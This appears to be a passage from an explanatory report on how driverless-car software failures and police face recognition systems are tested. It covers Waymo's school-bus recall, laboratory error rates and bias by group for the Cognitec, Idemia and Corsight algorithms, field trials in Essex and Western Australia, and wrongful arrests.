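The car detected the water and slowed but then kept going, so the failure was in its decision-making, and better sensors alone would not have fixed it. An inexpensive simulation of the planner alone could have exposed this by placing impassable water ahead on a 40 mph road and checking whether the car stopped. Waymo had shown a simulated flooded cul-de-sac earlier in the year, but driving into a cul-de-sac is a different problem from stopping on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

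Judging water depth is harder to test in simulation because muddy water hides the road surface, so testers need a track with a section they can flood to known depths. A supervised trial would probably have helped only if it ran during a storm, when a cautious company keeps its cars off the road.

### School buses: from the fix to the recall query

In October 2025 Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and traced the increase to the August update. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo reported that the fix had passed validation, and by 17 November every car had it.

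Recall 25E084 followed on 10 December. The cars already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing in them, but it put the defect on the public record. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the repair had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At least five happened after Waymo had told the district about its software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked Waymo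 to keep its cars off the streets when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). By late January the district's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is hidden in the public version. The query covers 2,895 cars and is not a finding against Waymo. NHTSA still listed it as open in mid-November.

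Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems. A citation requires a camera or a witness and then a decision by the police, and the first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to one. Schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer chances for incidents.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair shows that the problem continued, but without the dates nobody can tell how much the repair helped. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period since the repair includes perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there had been 15 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second (invented counts), most would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.7 to 0.7.

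The later incidents may also have had other causes. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reported that Waymo first said the car in the Atlanta case could not see the bus's lights and stop sign from its angle. Repairing how the software makes decisions would not fix a blocked view. In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, the repaired software stopped the car, but the car then drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

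Shadow mode was probably the best chance of catching the original fault. If Waymo had run the August version in the background on cars that the old version was driving, a program could have flagged every case in which the old version waited for a bus and the new one would have gone. But the cars would have encountered few school buses in June or July, so the engineers would have needed recordings from term time. Closed-loop simulation of the same encounters could also have found the fault, provided the simulated bus kept its stop arm out long enough for the car to start moving again.

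### How a low crash rate and a repeated failure can both be true

None of the school bus incidents that Waymo linked to the defect caused a collision, so they do not affect its crash rate. Even a few collisions would barely change it. At two million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 70 injury crashes a year. If its cars passed 100 stopped buses in that year and hit a child once, the rate would rise to 0.68, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

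Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about isolated incidents, since any fleet that drives that far will have some. A software fault is different because every car has it. One human driver passing a school bus doesn't lead drivers in other cities to do the same, but a bad update can cause the same mistake in every city where the fleet operates.

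The average so far indicates that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, at least on the kinds of streets the cars have driven. It doesn't measure how often the cars fail to stop for school buses. To know that, a school district needs the number of times the cars passed one of its stopped buses, divided by the number of its stopped buses they met.

Calculating the same ratio for human drivers would test Peña's claim, though they may not set a high standard. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January. Five had human drivers, and the sixth was the Waymo car, which had been the first to stop for the bus.

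## Laboratory tests of police face recognition

Laboratory testers of face recognition know who is in every photograph, so they can calculate an error rate by dividing the number of searches that went wrong by the number that could have gone wrong. To calculate how often driverless taxis pass stopped school buses, a school district would similarly need to count the stopped buses the taxis encountered.

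### How a face search works

A retrospective search compares the template of the probe image with every template in the reference database, then shows an operator the photographs that score above the match threshold, best match first. If the software can't find the face or the eyes, it makes no template and the search returns no photographs, which affects the test results. So does the maximum length of the list, which was 200 photographs in the British tests of retrospective search.

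Testers measure accuracy with two rates. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who aren't in it that return a match anyway. Without a threshold, meaning a minimum similarity score for a match, the software always returns somebody, so its FPIR is 100%.

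The share of matches that are wrong depends partly on how many of the people police search for are on file. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with software that finds 99% of the people who are on file (its TPIR) and returns a false match for 3% of those who aren't (its FPIR). If 500 of the people are on file, the software returns 495 right matches and 15 wrong ones. If only 100 are on file, it returns 99 right and 27 wrong, so about one match in five is wrong. Laboratory tests measure both rates, but not how many of a police force's suspects are on file.

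### How false matches grow with the database

Let *f* be the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A search of *N* photographs avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons stay below it, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)ᴺ. So:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

The table gives the result for a live watchlist, a laboratory database and the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million custody images in the national database, while POST reports 16.5 million.

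| False match rate per comparison (*f*) | 10,000 photographs | 180,000 photographs | 19 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.001% | 0.018% | 1.9% |
| One in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.18% | 17% |
| One in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.8% | 85% |

Even an error rate of one in a billion comparisons gives 19 false matches per 1,000 searches of the national database. As the database grows, police have to raise the match threshold to keep the false positive identification rate steady, which lowers the true positive identification rate.

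The formula wrongly assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a false match and that the comparisons are independent. Many people have several custody photographs, and a stranger who resembles one photograph probably resembles the others. Some probe faces also have many lookalikes, while others have none. Suppose half of all probes have a false match rate of zero and the other half have a rate of one in five million. The average is still one in 10 million, but the FPIR at 19 million photographs is 49% instead of the 85% the formula predicts. Searches with faces from the second group almost always return a false match.

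### Kinds of evaluation and the American tests

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 covers the testing of biometric systems, which recognise people by their bodies. It distinguishes three kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What testers do | What they can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Run the software on stored images with known answers | How cameras and officers affect the result |
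| Scenario | Run the complete system on volunteers in a setting that imitates real use | How real suspects behave |
| Operational | Measure the system during real use | Most misses, because nobody knows who everyone is |

The best-known technology evaluation is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on images the developers haven't seen. In one part, the software compares pairs of photographs. In another, it searches large databases, and NIST reports how many people each algorithm misses at a fixed false positive identification rate (FPIR). Fixing the FPIR makes the results comparable, because companies use different score scales and a threshold of 0.8 in one product has no relation to 0.8 in another.

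NIST also reports false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. The German company Cognitec supplies the face recognition algorithm for the Police National Database. In its 2018 submission, West African women aged 65 and over had the highest false match rate, at 1.9%. The rate was 0.5% in its 2024 submission, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

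These rates are per comparison. At a rate of 0.5%, a search against 1,000 similar women would return a false match more than 99% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. A threshold adequate for checking one person against one passport would therefore produce too many false matches in a search of a large database.

NIST's results for a company may not describe the software its customers use. British police use version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, which dates from 2020, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its 2024 submission to NIST falls between the two in accuracy and bias, and that its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. That may be true, but those improvements don't apply to the older version that police use.

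### The British test images

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes its direct test of the police version, which used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. NPL added about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and these three ethnic groups.

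The volunteers' pictures were custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs like those an officer might take in the street, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. To measure TPIR, the laboratory put a custody-style portrait of each volunteer in the database and ran 3,513 searches with the other pictures. To measure FPIR, it removed the volunteer's own portrait and ran 3,914 searches.

The pictures were much better than most images from a crime. Photographers retook any smartphone picture that was blurred or showed closed eyes. Every face had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most looked towards the camera. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or sunhats, but the tests included no dark doorways, distant CCTV cameras or half-hidden faces. Only 2% of Police Scotland's searches produce matches, which Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*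 links to poor photographs. Another possible cause is that many suspects are not on file.

### Cognitec, the algorithm in the national database

With no threshold, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory searched for people who were not on file. These are the results at a threshold of 0.80:

| Group | TPIR | FPIR | False matches per 1,000 searches for people not on file |
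|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 99 |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Everyone | 99.0% | 2.7% | 27 |

The software looks unfair only in its false positive identification rate (FPIR). Its true positive identification rate (TPIR) is slightly higher for Black women than for white people. FPIR also differs by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

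Small changes in the threshold change the results a lot. This table shows misses per 1,000 searches for people on file and false matches per 1,000 searches for people not on file.

| Threshold | Misses | False matches, everyone | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 149 | 716 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 32 | 385 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
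| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men.

The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police use, but it doesn't say what that threshold is. If the 99% figure comes from these images, the threshold can't have been much above 0.80, because at 0.85 the software found the right person in only 97.4% of searches. The threshold could have been lower than 0.80, and at 0.75 the software returned a false match in 38.5% of searches for Black women who were not on file.

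The gap between Black and white people is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The figure of 9.9% comes from only 60 women, with about ten pictures each. The laboratory used the differences between people to calculate a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Treating every picture as an independent test would have made the interval half as wide.

The false match rate for white people is even less certain. Its standard error equals the rate itself, which happens when one person accounts for every false match. A rate of 0.04% in roughly 1,600 searches probably means that only one search returned a false match. The claim that false matches are 100 times as common for Black women as for white women therefore depends on one white woman's picture. If the true rate for white people were 0.3%, the rate for Black people would still be 18 times as high.

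The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test and has a different mix of people. Black women made up a sixth of the laboratory's photographs but only 1% of the people in the arrest figures it cites. If the national database matches those figures, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did, and over 80 times as many of white women. If false matches also come only from a person's own group and the independence formula holds, the FPIR at 0.80 would rise to about 49% for Black women and 8% for white women. Both rates would be far higher than in the test, but the rate for Black women would be about six times the rate for white women, down from 100 times. This is a rough calculation, and measuring the actual rates would require a test on a database of the real size and mix.

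A false match harms the person wrongly matched in the database, not the person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared at the top of the list when the right person wasn't there. When it weighted the probe images to match arrests and used a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top candidates, while white men were 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top candidates. Applying a threshold increases this imbalance in relative terms but reduces the number of false matches for every group.

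### Idemia, the planned replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for its new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same volunteers and pictures. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a false one was 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

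This is a large improvement over Cognitec, but the test included only 60 Black women and used a small database. If each woman counts as one trial, zero false matches is consistent with a true rate of up to 5% by the rule of three. In the laboratory's figures, the FPIR falls tenfold for about every 480 points added to the threshold. If that trend continues, a threshold of 3,500 would give an FPIR of about 0.004% with 180,000 photographs and about 0.4%, or four false matches per 1,000 searches, with 19 million. Raising the threshold to 3,980 would reduce this to 0.4 per 1,000 and lose no true matches on the test pictures, although poor pictures would probably score lower.

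Group differences returned when the laboratory moved the threshold outside the gap. At a threshold of 2,010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. With so few volunteers, the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. Chance could plausibly explain them, but this does not show that the groups have equal rates.

The laboratory also excluded comparisons between identical twins among the volunteers from the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for both Cognitec and Idemia. Twins are an edge case because a comparison of one with the other scored as high as a typical true match. The software never confused them when both were on file, but if only one were on file, a search for the other would probably return the wrong twin at any useful threshold.

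### Corsight Apollo 4, for live use

Live face recognition software has to recognise people who are walking rather than posing. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Among the public walking past the cameras were 401 volunteers, who each did so about ten times, making 3,988 walks in total. The test still counts as a technology evaluation because the laboratory ran the software later on the saved video.

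The study used an unrealistically large watchlist of 180,000 faces to produce enough false alerts to count. It then scaled the false positive identification rate (FPIR) down in proportion to watchlist size, which is accurate when the rate is small.

| Threshold | False alerts in the test | Expected rate, watchlist of 1,800 | Expected rate, watchlist of 18,000 | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 91.7% |
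| 55 | 7 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 89.3% |
| 60 | 2 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 86.7% |

Some forces have used a setting of 55. The result at that setting comes from only seven false alerts, caused by three people. The rates for each group imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. The average of one in 5,700 is therefore a poor guide to any one person's risk. Most people would never cause a false alert, while someone who resembles a face on the watchlist could cause one repeatedly on the way to work.

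The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people in most live deployments. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about one in 370 with a watchlist of 18,000, and one in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory judged the software inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one. Approving a threshold therefore does not limit the risk unless the force also limits the size of the watchlist.

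At 55, the laboratory judged the software equitable even with the larger watchlist, because the differences between groups were not significant. The expected rate for Black women was about one in 1,200, close to the limit, and the standard error was as large as the rate. Under this rule, testing fewer people makes it easier for the software to pass, because significant differences are harder to find. A better rule would require the upper end of every group's confidence interval to stay below the limit.

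TPIR at 55 varied at least as much by location as by ethnicity or sex, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, although the mix of volunteers also changed between days. Every test day was bright and sunny, and the laboratory had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones. The results are therefore little evidence of how the system would perform on a wet December evening, which is one reason to run field trials such as the one in Essex.

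### Reusing the 2022 images

The laboratory originally collected these images to test NeoFace, a live face recognition algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Cognitec and Idemia searched the same faces, so an easier set of pictures can't explain why Idemia did better. Reusing the images also costs less than collecting new ones for every product.

The tests share the same 401 people, so they do not add up to a sample of 1,200. If those volunteers have few lookalikes, every test's results will be too favourable. The volunteers' reference portraits and probe images also date from the same year, and in the Corsight test from the same day, whereas a suspect's custody photograph may be ten years old. Idemia's perfect score means that these pictures are now too easy to show whether another system is better.

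The measured error rate is also less reliable if police choose the threshold using the same images. The Home Office plans to use the Idemia results to inform the settings of the new service. A threshold of 3,500 looks perfect partly because the laboratory could see where the gap in the scores was. The usual remedy is to set the threshold first and then test it on new people, preferably with pictures from real cases.

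### The threshold decision of November 2024

The policing minister, Jones (2026), told Parliament in *Police* that in March 2024 the Home Office received draft results showing possible bias in the Cognitec software. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British forces, then raised the threshold for all searches of the national database.

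The council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that it lowered the threshold later that month after forces complained. They complained because the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to police documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. According to the documents, "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

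At 25,000 searches a month, that fall means about 10,500 fewer searches a month with a lead. The argument for the lower threshold is that some of those leads would have identified dangerous people. A lead is also only intelligence, so an officer loses a few minutes rejecting a wrong face but cannot review a face the software never returned. In March 2026, Jones described the aim as balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

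The case for the higher threshold is that many of the lost leads were probably innocent people. According to the documents, the higher threshold also significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time.

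The laboratory results can't show which argument is stronger, because that depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced TPIR by only eight percentage points. Most of the 42-point fall must therefore have come from false matches, which the higher threshold is meant to remove, or from true matches on pictures much worse than the laboratory's, in which case the police were losing real suspects. The police could find out by taking solved cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect, repeating the searches at both thresholds and counting how many correct matches were lost.

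The public learned of the test results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had heard only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, so outsiders couldn't look up the error rates for that threshold in the laboratory's tables.

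The Home Office relies on the operator and the investigating officer to catch the errors, and it requires them to find other evidence before acting on a match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is less reassuring because forces have no reliable way of noticing such arrests, and the police inspectorate has since found that investigators didn't always corroborate matches before acting.

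The laboratory's tests excluded human review, so they provide no evidence of how well it works. Review can also reduce errors without reducing bias. If operators reject 90% of false matches in every group, the false match rate falls from 99 to about 10 per 1,000 for Black women and from 0.4 to 0.04 per 1,000 for white people, but the ratio stays the same. To close the gap, operators would have to be much better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white people.

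The Home Office's longer-term answer is the Idemia algorithm, which Jones said police "can" use at settings with no statistically significant bias. On 19 March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* whether police would have to keep to those settings. Six days later, in reply to a different question, Jones wrote that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, which raised and lowered it in 2024.

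## Field trials of police face recognition and the officers who use it

Police who scan an ordinary crowd don't know who is in it, so to measure missed matches on the street, testers have to add people whose identities they know.

### Planting volunteers in a crowd

When a live system reports a match, officers usually speak to the person and find out who it is. Police can therefore count and investigate false alerts, as Essex Police (2026) did after one on 19 October 2024. Missed matches go unrecorded because the system gives no alert.

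*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a UK government record, reports that over three days at the port of Holyhead in Wales, police software compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 and produced no alerts. The record has columns for correct and incorrect alerts but none for misses, so it doesn't show whether nobody on the watchlist passed the camera or the software missed everyone who did.

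A field trial with planted volunteers can tell these apart. The National Physical Laboratory used this procedure when it collected its street videos in 2022:

1. Staff photograph each volunteer for the watchlist.
2. Each volunteer wears a badge with a barcode, and staff scan it on every walk past the camera.
3. The volunteers walk among the public, alone or in pairs. Each round trip takes at least a minute, so that the testers can tell one walk from the next.
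4. The testers compare the log of walks with the alerts. A logged walk without the right alert is a miss, even if the camera never picked up the face.
5. The testers run the video again with the volunteers removed from the watchlist. Any alert on a volunteer is now false.

The volunteers walked among about 132,000 members of the public, so other people sometimes blocked the camera's view, as they would in normal use. Unlike the volunteers, a wanted person who notices the van may turn away or cross the road, so a trial like this probably overstates how many wanted people the police would find.

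### The Cambridge trial in Essex

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight. In a published impact assessment, the force had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that number came from tests of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use.

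The force also commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who tested the system between January and June 2025. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that 188 actors walked past marked police vans that were scanning the public in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55 that Essex was using, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others.

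Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that, as a result, an offender who walks past these cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black. This harm differs from a false alert because the people identified are on the watchlist. But if police find Black offenders more often than equally wanted white ones, enforcement still falls unequally.

False alerts were rare. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge report called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If false alerts fell on participants at random, the chance that at least four of the six would be Black is about 4%. If one of the four had belonged to another group, the chance of at least three would be 17%. Six people are enough to justify a larger test, but too few to measure the size of a bias.

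Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the study. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO, the data protection regulator, mentioned it in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Why the laboratory found far more people

The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, which reached Essex three months after the Cambridge study, gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% at the same threshold. The Cambridge study's small sample in Chelmsford can't explain the difference. Even if only 50 of the 188 actors were on the watchlist and each counted as a single trial, the 95% interval around the Cambridge result would run from about 37% to 65%.

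The equipment is a more plausible explanation. The laboratory replayed saved video from cameras in London and Cardiff, while the Cambridge researchers tested Essex's own vans, cameras and live processing. A badly placed camera or a slow computer could miss a face, so that the algorithm never compared it. The laboratory had also filmed only on sunny days.

The watchlist pictures may matter too. The laboratory used same-day portraits. Essex Police told the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory group, that poor pictures uploaded to the system were the main cause of its false positives. The supplier has since made the system reject low-resolution images. This should reduce false alerts, but the system can no longer find a wanted person if police have no better picture of them.

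The two studies may also have counted successes differently. If the software recognises a face on half of all walks and a volunteer walks past ten times, it will almost certainly recognise him at least once. The TPIR is then 50% if scored by walk, but nearly 100% if scored by person.

The studies' findings on ethnicity are closer than they seem, because both found that the software recognised Black men most often. In the laboratory's test, it recognised Black men on 94% of walks and white men on 86%, but the laboratory judged the variation between groups not statistically significant. The gap between those two groups alone is about three times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance, although picking the highest and lowest of six groups exaggerates it. Part of the gap may also come from the location, because more Black volunteers attended on the day when the system worked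 best.

The ethics committee advised Essex Police to bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) does not explain the difference in TPIR. It says both studies showed that the algorithm "performs at a high level" and omits the 50.7% figure. It also says neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report's comment on the six false alerts.

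Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, helped Essex choose a threshold. He advised against going above 55, because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. Lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought might not be worth it. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, the increase would be about one false alert in 43,000 faces, so the case against 51 is weaker for a small watchlist.

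Essex Police resumed live face recognition in April 2026 with a threshold of 55, the same as before the pause. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays the supplier's report of 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces. This is good evidence about false alerts, but Essex paused because the system found some groups more often than others. The figures don't include people the system missed, so they can't show whether that has changed. The supplier says it has reduced the disparity, but only another trial with planted volunteers could confirm this on the street.

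### Western Australia's error rates

Police in Western Australia ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. After three months, the system had scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned, but 3.8% of the alerts were wrong.

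The final figures, from the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, are 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts, nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests. Each possible denominator answers a different question:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does scanning a face cause a false alert? | 9 of 1,380,882 faces | 0.00065%, or 1 in 153,000 |
| How often is an alert wrong? | 9 of 292 alerts | 3.1% |
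| How often does the system miss someone on the watchlist? | Misses divided by listed people who passed | Unknown |

A passer-by can use the first rate to judge how likely a false alert is, and an officer can use the second to judge how far to trust an alert. As in retrospective searches, the second rate also depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. If false alerts occurred there at the trial's average rate, one or two of the 15, or about 10%, would have been false. An officer at a family event should therefore be more sceptical of an alert than an officer outside a busy station, even with the same software and threshold.

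The third rate could most affect how the trial is assessed. The trial produced 283 correct alerts. If the system finds 89% of the listed people who pass, it missed about 35. If it finds 50.7%, as in Chelmsford, it missed about 275. These British rates are only examples, because the software and conditions may differ. The force cites work by the National Physical Laboratory and NIST for accuracy testing, and its published results do not include a count of misses.

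Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants the error rate calculated as a share of arrests. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports his view that the true rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court. If half of them are not convicted, he says, the error rate is 50%. But the software can correctly identify a person whom a court then acquits, so a failure to convict does not show that the software was wrong. Conviction rates do matter for judging whether the arrests were worthwhile.

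Police Commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest and that each ended in a conversation. This suggests that the officers' checks worked, but nine cases are too few to show that the checks are reliable. If officers wrongly arrested people after 28% of false alerts, there would still be a 5% chance of no arrests in nine false alerts.

### What the police inspectorate found

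The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its report on retrospective searches in November 2026. Two forces each made over 25,000 requests for these searches in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, inspectors found the tool useful because officers can quickly identify suspects and missing or dead people without comparing photographs by hand. Police also have less need to publish suspects' pictures in the media, which spares people some exposure. But Biometric Update reports that forces generally couldn't show how much the searches had improved their performance.

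Some problems began with the probe image. Auditors found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting. The campaign group Liberty reports in *Facial Recognition* that some forces have also searched with photofits, composite pictures made from a witness's description. The laboratory's error rates come from clear photographs, so they don't apply to any of these images.

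Some investigators, especially less experienced ones, didn't know that a match is intelligence they have to corroborate, not evidence. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on results, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database at the same time. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any face recognition training in the past year. Biometric Update also reports that roughly one-third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. (It does not.)

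The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, and those who replied may know more or less than the rest. It also covered only people with access to the database, which many of the investigators who act on matches don't have. Inspectors found that guidance and training are mostly aimed at the database's operators, so these investigators' understanding could well be worse.

Records were often missing too. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to LBC's figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none. Even a complete audit of 1% would miss most rare errors. If, hypothetically, 30 searches a year led to wrongful arrests, a random 1% sample would have a 26% chance of including at least one of them.

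The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to wrongful arrests. To find out, it would need a record of each search, the faces returned, the operator's decision and the outcome. It would also need to know how many searches involved each ethnic group, since a count of arrests alone can't show whether a disparity comes from biased software or from police searching for some groups more often. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, says forces aren't recording how they use the technology, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason.

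### Two wrongful arrests

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report that face recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

The first failure was the false match. The software can return only people whose photographs are on file, so if the burglar's isn't, it can at best return a lookalike. According to the *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews any confirmed match and considers all the available evidence. So either two people accepted the wrong face or somebody skipped a step. The distance was another warning. Burglars do travel, but before arresting Choudhury, an officer could have looked for evidence connecting him to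 the city, such as phone or travel records.

The case of Robert Williams, which Kashmir Hill described in her 2020 New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, shows the steps in more detail. In 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit, and the shop's cameras recorded him.

| Step | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | An examiner with the state police used a still from the surveillance video | The picture was too poor for a reliable comparison |
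| Search | The software returned Williams's driving licence photograph | It matched the wrong man |
| Report | The state police sent his name to Detroit with a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest | The Detroit police did not find independent evidence |
| Line-up | A security contractor picked Williams from six photographs | She had seen only the video, not the theft |
| Arrest | Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours | Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft |

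The warning on the report was accurate and clear, but police still arrested Williams. As in Robert Dillon's case in Florida, the line-up was not independent of the face search, because the software had already produced a lookalike. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

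These cases show where the checks can fail, so testers can use them to decide what to include in a trial. They became public because the men could show that police had the wrong person and lawyers or journalists took an interest, so testers can't use them to estimate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests.

### How well reviewers catch false matches

White, Dunn and colleagues tested reviewers of an Australian passport system in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants compared a photograph with similar faces that the software had chosen from a large database, and decided whether any showed the same person. Participants were wrong more than half the time for adult faces.

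Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist examiners with long training did about 20 percentage points better. Experience alone therefore seems a poor safeguard, although selection and intensive training may help. The British operators are trained, but the researchers didn't test them, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

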